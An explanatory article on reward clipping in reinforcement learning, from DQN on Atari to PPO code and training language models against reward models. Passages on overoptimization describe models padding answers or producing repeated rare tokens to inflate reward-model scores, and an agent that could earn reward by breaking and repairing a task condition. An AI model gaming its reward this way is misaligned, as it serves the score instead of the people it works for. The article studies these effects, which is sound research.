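# Reward clipping, from Atari deep Q-learning to language-model training on human feedback

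## What is reward clipping?

Reward clipping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The developer picks a range, such as −1 to 1, and the training code replaces any reward above it with the upper limit and any reward below it with the lower limit. The technique became widely known through *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a DeepMind paper on game-playing agents. The researchers clipped rewards so that one learning rate could work for games with very different scoring scales, but noted that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Developers now also use clipping with language models, to limit the scores that a separately trained model gives to the language model's answers.

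### Rewards, returns and policies

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. In the Atari experiments, the agent received images of the screen, and its reward at each step was the change in the game score.

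A move in a game may pay off only thousands of steps later, so training cannot aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 two steps later give a return of 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1.

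The return is not known in advance, so the agent works with expected returns. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behavior in that state. An action with a poor expected return can still have a positive advantage if the alternatives are worse.

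Q-learning, the method behind the Atari agents, learns the action values and needs no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and now and then a random one in order to explore. Its estimates rest on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. After each step, the learner uses the reward it just received to compute the bracketed expression and compares the result with its estimate on the left. The difference is the temporal-difference error, and training adjusts the estimates to reduce it. Mnih and colleagues used a neural network for the estimates and named it a deep Q-network, or DQN.

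Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. One neural network outputs the action probabilities and another estimates V. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one, with a limit that keeps each update small. In Q-learning, the reward is part of the target, so an unexpected reward of 1,000 produces an error of about 1,000, whereas PPO uses the reward to compute the advantage, which depends on how the reward compares with what the agent already expected.

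### Training a language model on human feedback

A chatbot has no game score, so its developers have to build a reward. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use many of these preference pairs to train a reward model, usually a language model with one extra output, which reads a prompt and a whole response and returns a single number, the reward model score. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and PPO or a similar algorithm adjusts the language model. The whole response counts as one action with one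 reward, and developers usually don't use discounting. To keep the model from changing too much, they subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. In practice, the code estimates the KL divergence as log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the log-probability of the response y to the prompt x under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. If these are −40 and −50, the estimate is 10, and a penalty weight of 0.1 takes 1 point off the score.

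This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score a reward model gives doesn't change the loss, so the scale has no natural zero or maximum. Whether a score of 5 is high depends on the reward model, so a clip range of −5 to 5 can clip few scores from one model and many from another.

The reward model also only approximates human judgment, and a strong optimizer will exploit the places where the two differ. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward model score while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. Lambert thinks some overoptimization is unavoidable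 because the reward is a learned model.

An inflated score is a reward model score far above what a single response's true quality deserves. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful than a short one, and strings of repeated rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that score well because of an accident in the reward model's training. A training run can overoptimize through many small overestimates without any extreme outlier, which affects how much overoptimization a cap on scores can catch.

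The KL penalty is still the usual defense in this kind of training, but it has become rarer elsewhere. According to Lambert, many developers turn it off when they reward models for answers that a program can check, such as answers to math problems.

### The formula and its variants

For a reward r and a clip range from a to b, the definition is

clip(r, a, b) = min(max(r, a), b)

The inner step raises any reward below the floor a to a, and the outer step lowers any reward above the ceiling b to b. For a reward of 12 and a range of −1 to 1, max(12, −1) gives 12 and min(12, 1) gives 1.

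In games, the code clips each reward before adding them up, so the return can still exceed the clip range. In the example above, with γ = 0.9, clipping turns the rewards of 1 and 10 into 1 and 1, and the return drops from 9.1 to 1.81. An agent that collects a hundred rewards of 10 has an undiscounted return of 100 after clipping. A language model usually gets one score per response, so the clip range bounds its whole return except the KL penalty.

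Several rules are called reward clipping or are used in its place. The table shows what each one does to the same five rewards. The rules that need statistics use an assumed mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 for recent rewards. The moving window extends two standard deviations to either side of the mean, and its second row shows the rule later in training, when the mean has risen to 6.

| Rule | −7 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 12 |
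|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN rule: clip to −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign function | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling only, at 5 | −7 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Normalize, then clip to −5 and 5 | −4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Moving window, early (−3 to 5) | −3 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Moving window, later (2 to 10) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The first two rows differ in one cell because the original papers worded the rule differently. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues wrote that they "fixed" all positive rewards to be 1 and all negative rewards to be −1, which is the sign function. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they "clipped" positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1, which is clipping in the strict sense. The choice makes no difference for Atari, since game scores change by whole points. Reward model scores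 are fractional, so the sign function would be far more drastic there, keeping only whether a score is above or below zero.

Clipping rewards only at an upper limit leaves low rewards unchanged. This suits developers who worry only about scores that are too high.

When rewards are normalized before clipping, the limits of −5 and 5 count standard deviations, so they catch outliers whatever the original scale. Subtracting the mean also moves the zero point, which is why a reward of 0.4 comes out negative in the table. Some implementations avoid this by dividing without subtracting. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine features of OpenAI's standard PPO code that the original description of PPO barely mentions or leaves out. One of them, reward scaling, divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards.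 Another clips rewards to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. The study showed that several of the nine features matter a great deal for performance, but limited computing power meant that only the first four were tested in every combination. Those four include reward scaling but not reward clipping, so the study did not measure the separate effect of clipping.

The moving window's limits change during training, and rewards between them stay unchanged. Early on, the window lowers a reward of 12 to 5, just as the fixed ceiling does. Once the mean has risen, the window lowers 12 only to 10, while the fixed ceiling still gives 5. The lower limit rises too, so the later window raises a reward of −7 to 2. The normalize-then-clip rule also gives different results over time because it uses recent statistics. It turns a reward of 12 into 5 early on, but into 3 once the mean is 6.

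### Other operations called clipping

Reinforcement learning code often clips several quantities, so saying that a system "uses clipping" can refer to any of several operations. The PPO code in Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing, has separate settings for PPO's clipped objective, value-function clipping and gradient clipping, none of which clips the rewards.

Clipping the temporal-difference error limits how much one surprising step can change the value estimates. Gradient clipping limits the size of a parameter update; in the code that Engstrom and colleagues examined, it scales the combined gradient down whenever its length exceeds 0.5. Clipping the value loss limits how much the value network can lower its loss by moving its predictions away from their previous values in one round of training. Ratio clipping, PPO's defining feature, limits how much the policy gains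 from changing the probability of an action it has just tried.

These four operations affect how the learner uses data to update its parameters. Only reward clipping changes the objective, which is the sum of rewards the agent is supposed to maximize. Error clipping comes closest to doing the same, but it only biases the estimate of an action's value. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its true value is 1, but an estimate learned from errors clipped between −1 and 1 settles near 0.11. Clipping the reward to 1 instead changes the action's true value to 0.1.

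Ratio clipping needs a closer look, because people confuse it with reward clipping most easily. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If A is 1 and the update has already made the action 1.5 times as likely, the expression equals 1.2 and stays at 1.2 however much further ρ rises. The gradient is zero and the action gets no further push. If A is −1 at the same ratio, the minimum picks the unclipped term, −1.5, and training goes on lowering the probability. The limit therefore bites only where the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction. The advantage inside the formula can be as large as the rewards make it.

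Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, list reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward, among the problems that ratio clipping brings to language-model training. Their abstract alone could easily be misread as evidence against capping reward model scores. They argue that inside the permitted range the objective simply maximizes the advantage without restraining the policy, and that outside it the gradient vanishes, so nothing pulls the policy back. They replace the clipped objective with ρA − |A|(ρ − 1)²/(2ε), whose penalty term grows smoothly with the distance of ρ from 1.

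They then trained Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on human-preference rewards with each objective and changed nothing else. Under the clipped objective, responses grew longer as the reward rose. The two models did about equally well on the raw version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, with win rates of 18.17 for the clipped objective and 17.08 for the penalty. On the version that corrects for length, the win rates were 7.25 for the clipped objective and 11.26 for the penalty. On IFEval, a test of exact instruction-following, the starting model scored 59.59, the model trained with clipping 47.00 and the model trained with the penalty 55.64. This is decent evidence, from one model of modest size, that the form of the policy update affects how readily a model pads its answers to raise its score from a reward model. Both runs treated the reward scores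 in the same way, so the comparison doesn't test whether capping them would have helped.

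## Why did the Atari agents clip their rewards?

### One set of settings for every game

Mnih and colleagues wanted one method that could learn many Atari games from what a human player sees on the screen. Earlier programs had relied on features that people designed by hand. They tested their method on seven games in 2013, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and on 49 games in 2015. They trained a new network for each game but kept the network design, the learning algorithm and settings such as the learning rate the same across games. A method that needs retuning for every new game is less general.

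The games' scoring systems made this hard. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball (Sullivan et al., 2023, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*). These totals depend on how often a game gives rewards as well as how large the rewards are. Some games give a reward at every step, while others give none until the player has learned a complicated sequence of moves.

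Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards only during training and evaluated the finished agents on the games' real scores. Clipping makes it easier to find one learning rate that works across the games because, in their words, it "limits the scale of the error derivatives". Although clipping discarded information about the size of rewards, the 2013 agents beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. The loss of information was clearly tolerable, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much it hurt performance.

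Clipping requires no statistics or advance knowledge about a game's rewards. Dividing each game's rewards by a suitable number would require knowing their scale. In supervised learning, developers can work out the scale before training because the network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. A game-playing agent starts without that information, and its returns grow as it improves. A person could pick the divisor for each game, but DeepMind wanted to avoid game-specific tuning.

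Clipping assumes that collecting rewards often is about as good as collecting a large total. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), a DeepMind paper that Mnih co-wrote, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues objected that clipping still brings in knowledge about Atari. They thought the assumption was a good rule of thumb for Atari but saw no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

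### From a large reward to a harmful update

The DQN loss is the square of the temporal-difference error, the gap between the target y and the estimate Q(s, a). Leaving out a constant factor, each training step changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · (y − Q(s, a)) · ∇Q(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate and ∇Q(s, a) is the gradient of the estimate, the direction of parameter change that raises the estimate fastest. Suppose a new network's estimates are all near zero. The first point in Pong gives an error of about 1, and the first 1,600-point ghost in Ms. Pac-Man gives an error of about 1,600, so if the gradients are similar, the parameters move 1,600 times as far. A learning rate low enough for Ms. Pac-Man makes learning in Pong extremely slow, and a rate that suits Pong makes the steps in Ms. Pac-Man far too large.

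The gradient is a reliable guide to the error only near the network's current parameters. Deep networks are highly nonlinear, and van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a large update can push the parameters into a region where the error is high. All of the network's estimates share the same parameters, so an update after eating one ghost can also spoil the estimates for screens with no ghosts.

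Q-learning can make this worse because the target contains the network's own estimates. If an update pushes the estimate for a state too high, the error enters the targets for the states that lead to it. Mnih and colleagues knew that Q-learning had diverged in earlier work with nonlinear networks. Their agent also kept its last million frames in memory and trained on random batches of 32 stored steps, so it could train on a single huge reward again long after earning it.

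### Why the lower layers suffer most

Reward scale has a stronger effect on a network's lower layers than on its last layer. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered a network whose last layer multiplies learned features by weights W. The size of an update to W is proportional to the error. They saw no problem with this, since larger targets need larger weights. An update to the layers below is proportional to the error multiplied by W. Both the error and W grow in proportion to the targets, so the lower-layer updates grow with the square of the targets' scale.

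In a network with a single feature, doubling the scale of the targets can quadruple the updates to the lower layer. Let the estimate be w · h, where h = θ · x and the input x is 1. Suppose θ is 1, the weight w has settled near 10 because the targets are about 10, and the estimate is off by 1. The update to w is proportional to error times feature, 1 × 1 = 1, and the update to θ is proportional to error times weight, 1 × 10 = 10. If the targets and the error double, and w settles near 20, the update to w doubles to 2, but the update to θ rises to 2 × 20 = 40. As van Hasselt and colleagues put it, the lower-layer updates quadruple "for no clear reason", since the last layer already takes care of the scale. This happens only once w has grown to match the targets. In a new network with small weights, the lower-layer updates grow only in proportion to the error.

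This derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the Atari agents used an optimizer called RMSProp, which divides each part of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size. When every reward in a game is 100 times larger, this division should cancel most of that factor. It helps less when large rewards are rare, because the running measure is still small when one arrives.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the effect of rare large values on a toy problem outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 and output their values, but once every 1,000 samples they gave it the number 65,535. Of the learning rates they tried, a low one worked best for plain gradient descent. It avoided harmful updates when the large number appeared but left the error almost flat in between. RMSProp gave very similar results. Unlike in Q-learning,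 the network's own estimates didn't feed back into its training, so the toy problem probably understates the trouble that rare large rewards can cause in Q-learning.

### How far gradients differ across 57 games

The same team then measured gradients on 57 Atari games. They trained Double DQN with reward clipping, without clipping, and with Pop-Art instead of clipping. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that chooses the next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another. Pop-Art rescales the learning targets using running statistics. For each game, they took the median length of the gradient vector during training.

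For 95% of the games, the median gradient norms spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art, from roughly 1 to 20. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that without clipping or Pop-Art, no single learning rate could work, because the updates would be far too small in some games or far too large in others.

The measurement supports the original reason for clipping but also shows that clipping solved only part of the problem. The remaining spread is probably there because clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards come. With the discount factor of 0.99 that these agents used, a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step has values near 100, while a game that gives a reward of 1 once every thousand steps has an average value of 0.1. Their targets therefore differ by a factor of about a thousand,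 even though each reward is the same size.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about the effect of reward clipping alone, for two reasons. First, the unclipped version also dropped the clipping of temporal-difference errors, which DQN had used since 2015, and this may explain some of the gap between six orders of magnitude and four. Second, the gradient lengths are not the lengths of the steps the agents took, because an optimizer like RMSProp shrinks some of the differences in length before it updates the parameters.

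### How clipping became a default

Researchers who built on DQN mostly kept its reward clipping. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues listed four improvements to DQN and two alternative methods for Atari, and wrote that none of the six papers dealt with reward clipping or explicitly discussed its effects on performance or behavior.

Clipping persisted partly because it became part of the preprocessing. Atari code usually puts a series of "wrappers" between the game and the learner, each of which changes what the learner receives. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early experiment in training agents on people's comparisons of short clips of behavior, lists in its appendix the "standard set" of wrappers taken from the 2015 DQN paper. They repeat each action for four frames, stack four frames together, end an episode when the player loses a life, and clip rewards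 to between −1 and 1. A researcher who copied the set got reward clipping along with the image handling. The Atari wrapper in OpenAI's Baselines, a widely copied collection of reinforcement learning code, applies the sign function to rewards, which matches the 2013 wording of the rule.

Rewards learned from human comparisons have no natural scale, so the researchers in the same experiment also had to choose one. They normalized the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the settings they had used with the real game scores.

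Reward clipping has a different role in PPO code for simulated robots. Baselines first scales each reward as Engstrom and colleagues describe, dividing it by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards, and then clips the result.

The divisor is usually much larger than a typical reward because it is computed from a sum over many steps. If rewards vary independently around zero and γ is 0.99, the standard deviation of the rolling sum is about 7 times that of a single reward. A reward would then have to be about 70 standard deviations from zero to reach a limit of 10. So the Atari rule changes nearly every reward above 1, while the PPO limit should rarely affect anything except extreme outliers, or rewards early in training, when the running statistics are based on little data.

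This PPO code spread widely. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces its history and identifies a version from January 2020 as the base that later libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL matched closely. Revisions to the code affected results. The post's table of published scores lists 114 points on Breakout for a version from October 2018 and 409 for the 2020 version. Because scores differed so much between versions of the same program, developers had good reason to copy every detail, even if no one knew what it did.

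### What the implementation studies tested

Engstrom and colleagues measured the combined effect of PPO's nine coding extras. On Walker2d, a simulated walking task, full PPO scored 3,292 and a version without the extras scored 2,735. The scores were 2,513 and 2,142 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 806 and 674 on Humanoid. They did not isolate the effect of each extra, so reward clipping's share of these gains could be large, zero or negative.

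Their appendix has a more direct clue. They searched over combinations of the extras, including the reward range, for a variant of PPO without ratio clipping. The best combination clipped rewards to between −30 and 30 on Walker2d, −10 and 10 on Humanoid, and −2.5 and 2.5 on Hopper. Walker2d and Hopper used the same kind of reward normalization, yet their ranges differ by a factor of 12. This is weak evidence against a universal best range, because the search changed several other settings at once. In each task, the selected reward range was the same as the range for the agent's observations, so the search might have selected a range because of its effect on the observations.

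A much larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks to compare over 50 design choices. Its experiments on normalization and clipping covered observations, value estimates, advantages and gradients, but its list of choices includes neither reward clipping nor reward scaling.

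Two of their results still bear on the reasons for clipping. Value normalization, which trains the value network on rescaled targets, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. They weren't sure why, but suspected that the scale changes how fast the value network learns. So the scale of the targets matters in robot control too, although correcting it doesn't always help. They also tested the Huber loss, which treats small errors like the squared loss but limits the gradient from large ones, much as DQN's error clipping does. It did worse than the squared loss on all five tasks, whatever the threshold. But these agents normalized their value targets by default, so they had less need for protection against large errors.

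The ICLR Blog Track post states that it aims to reproduce the reference code accurately rather than test which details matter. It is therefore a good guide to what developers copied, but it doesn't show whether they needed to copy it.

The most direct test of clipping in PPO came from Sullivan and colleagues, who trained agents on 57 Atari games with and without it. They mainly wanted to study a set of techniques for handling different reward scales, taken from another algorithm, DreamerV3. PPO with these techniques performed about as well as PPO with reward clipping, and significantly better than PPO with neither. This implies that removing clipping made ordinary PPO worse, so the 2013 decision to clip rewards also suited a quite different algorithm.

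Smaller gradients may not be the only reason clipping helped. Sullivan and colleagues note that clipping also weights all nonzero rewards equally, which makes rewards effectively more frequent. An agent that earns many small rewards and a few huge ones gets a steadier signal when they all count the same. Some of the benefit may therefore come from replacing the goal of a high score with a different one that is easier to learn.

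## How does clipping change what an agent is trained to do?

Some changes to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which changes do this in every environment, and clipping is not one of them. Even an agent that learns perfectly from clipped rewards can end up with a policy that earns fewer points than another available policy.

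### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change how policies rank. If one policy has an expected return of 9 and another has 7, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes these 90 and 70, and the first is still better.

Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if the agent cannot change how long an episode lasts. Suppose a robot in a maze receives −1 at every step until it finds the exit. Leaving after 5 steps gives −5 and leaving after 20 steps gives −20, so the robot should hurry. If the developer adds 2 to each reward, those episodes give 5 and 20, and the robot does best by never leaving. When all episodes have the same length, the constant adds the same total to each, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In most Atari games, episode length varies because an agent that survives keeps playing. Subtracting the mean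 from each reward also adds a constant, so it carries the same risk.

The remaining safe change is potential-based shaping. Developers often add extra rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. In the potential-based form, they choose a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

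F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials cancel over an episode. For example, with γ = 1, a route through four states with potentials 2, 5, 3 and 0 earns extra rewards of 3, −2 and −3, for a total of −2. A route that goes straight from the first state to the last also earns an extra −2. If the final state always has a potential of 0, every route from the same start earns the same total extra reward, so the shaping does not change how the routes rank. The discounted sum cancels in the same way when γ is below 1.

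Shaping rewards that don't come from a potential can go wrong. If a developer gives an agent a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal and no penalty for a step away, the agent can collect unlimited reward by stepping back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to such rewards.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows the converse, that any change outside these classes may make a worse policy look best unless the developer can assume more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this work by characterizing the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies. Some further changes are harmless for a particular task, such as lowering the reward for an action that the best policy never takes, which leaves that policy the best.

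Clipping cannot be reproduced by any combination of the safe changes to reward, which are positive scaling, adding a constant and potential-based shaping. Suppose two actions lead from the same state to the same next state, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 200. Scaling by a positive number k and adding a shaping reward F gives 10k + F and 200k + F. F is the same in both because it depends only on the states, and any added constant would also be the same. Clipping to between −1 and 1 turns both rewards into 1, but the two expressions are equal only if k is 0, which positive scaling rules out. An agent with the original rewards should always take the 200, while an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer it.

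### Counting rewards instead of adding them up

In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600, according to van Hasselt and Hessel's 2018 DeepMind blog post, *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*. Suppose the agent has time either to eat five pellets, for 50 points, or to catch one 200-point ghost. If each reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, the pellets bring 5 and the ghost brings 1, so the worse choice now has five times the reward of the better one. Even catching four ghosts worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points, a total of 3,000 in the game, brings only 4 after clipping.

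Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if all nonzero rewards are larger than 1, clipping makes the agent maximize how often it gets a positive reward rather than its total reward. Most Atari scores come close to meeting this condition, because game points are whole numbers and clipping leaves a reward of 1 unchanged. Because of discounting, the agent also prefers rewards that come sooner.

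After clipping, rewards of very different sizes can look the same to the agent. For this reason, Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls the rewards partially observable, a term researchers normally use for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier work attributed poor results in some Atari games to clipping.

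Clipping can also make the agent's total reward depend on when it scores. If the code adds up the points from the four frames of a repeated action before clipping, two 100-point hits during one action give a reward of 1, while the same hits during consecutive actions give a total of 2. The game awards 200 points either way, but the clipped agent has an incentive to spread its hits out. A language model that gets one score per response can't spread its rewards out, so this problem mostly affects tasks with many rewards per episode.

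### Cheap losses and undervalued gambles

Clipping also shrinks large penalties. Suppose a plan brings three rewards of 1 and then one of −100. Its total is −97, but clipping each reward to between −1 and 1 raises the total to 2, so training will teach the agent to repeat the plan. Similarly, an action that gives 1 nine times in ten and −100 once in ten has an expected reward of −9.1. Clipping raises this to 0.8, so the agent will prefer the action to doing nothing. After clipping, two rewards of 1 outweigh any single loss, however large. This would be a serious problem for a developer who uses a large negative reward to keep a robot away from dangerous actions. Clipping only at an upper limit avoids the problem, since the plan's total stays at −97.

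A ceiling, by contrast, makes gambles with a large prize less attractive. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5, but a ceiling of 5 reduces it to 2.5, so the agent is trained to take the sure 4. Raising the prize to 1,000 makes no difference, because the agent still receives 5 when it wins. The gamble would need a winning chance of more than 80% to beat the sure 4.

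A lower limit on rewards makes the agent take gambles it should refuse. With a limit of −5, a sure loss of 4 still counts as −4, but an even chance of losing 10 or nothing counts as −2.5 instead of its true expected reward of −5, so the agent prefers the gamble. An agent trained with both an upper and a lower limit is therefore too cautious about large gains and too willing to risk large losses. These effects are largest when the clip range is narrow compared with the rewards. They should be small in PPO code for simulated robots, where the limit is far above a typical scaled reward.

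Hessel and colleagues mention that clipping may change an agent's exploration and willingness to take risks, among other things, but they leave the question for later research. The arithmetic above shows only which policy clipping favors. An agent may not find that policy, and how far its behavior moves toward it depends on the game and on how well the agent learns.

### A loop that pays

In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used clipping in a way that undoes the guarantee of potential-based shaping. They trained language models on multi-step tasks, such as finding and moving objects in a simulated household or buying a product from a simulated shop. A second model read each attempt and noted which conditions for success each step established, broke or repaired. The potential was the share of conditions that held, and a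 condition counted for less while another condition that it depended on was broken. The extra reward for each step was the change in potential. In most experiments, they clipped this reward to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep its scale similar to that of the final reward for success.

Suppose a task has three conditions, each depending on the one before, and all three hold. The agent then breaks the first condition, repairs the mistake and establishes the condition again. The table applies the paper's formula to each step.

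| Step | Potential after the step | Unclipped reward | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the first condition | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair the mistake | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Establish the condition again | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.3 |

The task is back where it started, but the agent has gained 0.3 in reward because clipping cut most of the single large loss and much less of the two smaller gains. An agent could in principle repeat this loop for as long as the episode lasts, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that their clipped reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

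They also checked whether their agents learned to exploit the loop. Across 57,600 attempts at household tasks in three training runs, between 1.2% and 1.5% contained a break and a repair of the same condition, and the share did not rise steadily during training. On average, clipping took away slightly more reward than it added. This is reassuring, but each run lasted only 150 training steps and the models were small. An agent also had to make the second model record a mistake and a repair before it could earn anything from the loop.

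Clipping may still have reduced performance in another way. In the simulated shop, a small model trained with the clipped reward bought the right product in 63.0% of cases, against 67.7% with the unclipped reward and 65.9% with no shaping reward. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to clipping shrinking the reward for the large changes in potential that occur when the agent opens or abandons a product. They compared these versions on the same 256 tasks they used for the reported results, so the gap of 4.7 points is suggestive at best.

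An earlier experiment from the same project shows how much the balance between gains and losses can matter. Chen and colleagues kept only the positive part of a related shaping reward, which amounts to a floor of 0. Between the first and second half of training, the agents doubled the number of progress rewards they collected per attempt, from 8.6 to 17.3, but their success rate at the task fell from 17% to 14%. This did not happen when the reward included both gains and losses.

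### When clipping is harmless or helpful

Clipping changes nothing if every reward already lies inside the clip range. In Pong, each reward is −1, 0 or 1, so clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves the rewards unchanged. It also has no effect on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control tasks whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Clipping is also safe when all the nonzero rewards have the same size. In a game that gives either 0 or 100 points at each step, clipping to 1 has the same effect as dividing every reward by 100, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Clipping can also be safe when rewards have very different sizes, if the agent never has to give up one kind of reward to get another. For example, an agent that meets every ghost on its way to the next pellet loses nothing by valuing ghosts and pellets equally. Ng and colleagues' result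 allows for exceptions like this, which depend on further assumptions about the environment.

In other games, clipping helps by changing the objective. Small, frequent rewards can guide a new agent long before it is good enough to reach the large ones, and clipping gives the small rewards more relative weight. This works as long as the policy that collects rewards most often also collects a high unclipped total.

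Hessel and colleagues found indirect evidence that clipping helps partly by changing the objective. They trained an actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function together, on 57 Atari games. Pop-Art, which controls scale without changing the rewards, did worse overall than clipping. If clipping helped only by controlling scale, Pop-Art should have matched it. They concluded that maximizing a weighted frequency of rewards is "a very good heuristic in many Atari games". But their experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism, and clipping could have helped mostly by making the learning signal less noisy.

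### Ms. Pac-Man, Centipede and Time Pilot

In van Hasselt and colleagues' 2016 experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no more interest in ghosts than in pellets, while the agent with unclipped rewards and Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In a 2018 blog post, van Hasselt and Hessel made the stronger claim that clipped agents eat only pellets and never chase ghosts. The two descriptions are consistent, since an agent that values ghosts and pellets equally should mostly eat pellets, because pellets lie still and ghosts have to be caught.

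The evidence for this behavior is videos and game scores, which don't count how many ghosts each agent ate. The unclipped agent also used Pop-Art and, as in the gradient measurements, dropped error clipping. But it seems unlikely that either change would make an agent pursue ghosts without the difference in reward, so the clipped reward is by far the most likely cause.

In Centipede, removing clipping greatly improved the score of the 2016 agent, which used a form of Q-learning. Hessel and colleagues saw a similar gain with their actor-critic agent and reported that the clipped version got stuck in poor policies. Because the two learning methods are quite different, the problem probably lies in the clipped rewards rather than in either algorithm.

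In the shooting game Time Pilot, by contrast, the agent trained with clipped rewards scored more points over a long game. The agent with unclipped rewards learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which brings many points and moves the game on to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Its strategy was safer, although it looks like worse play.

van Hasselt and colleagues explain the result by the agents' short-sightedness. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, which they say limits the agents to rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. The game runs at 60 frames per second and an agent chooses an action every four frames, so it makes 15 choices per second. A reward 12 seconds away is 180 actions away and has a weight of 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 0.16. At 30 seconds the weight is about 0.01. The final test allowed up to 30 minutes of play,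 or 27,000 actions, and counted every point equally. As Castro notes, this kind of evaluation uses a different objective from the one most agents optimize.

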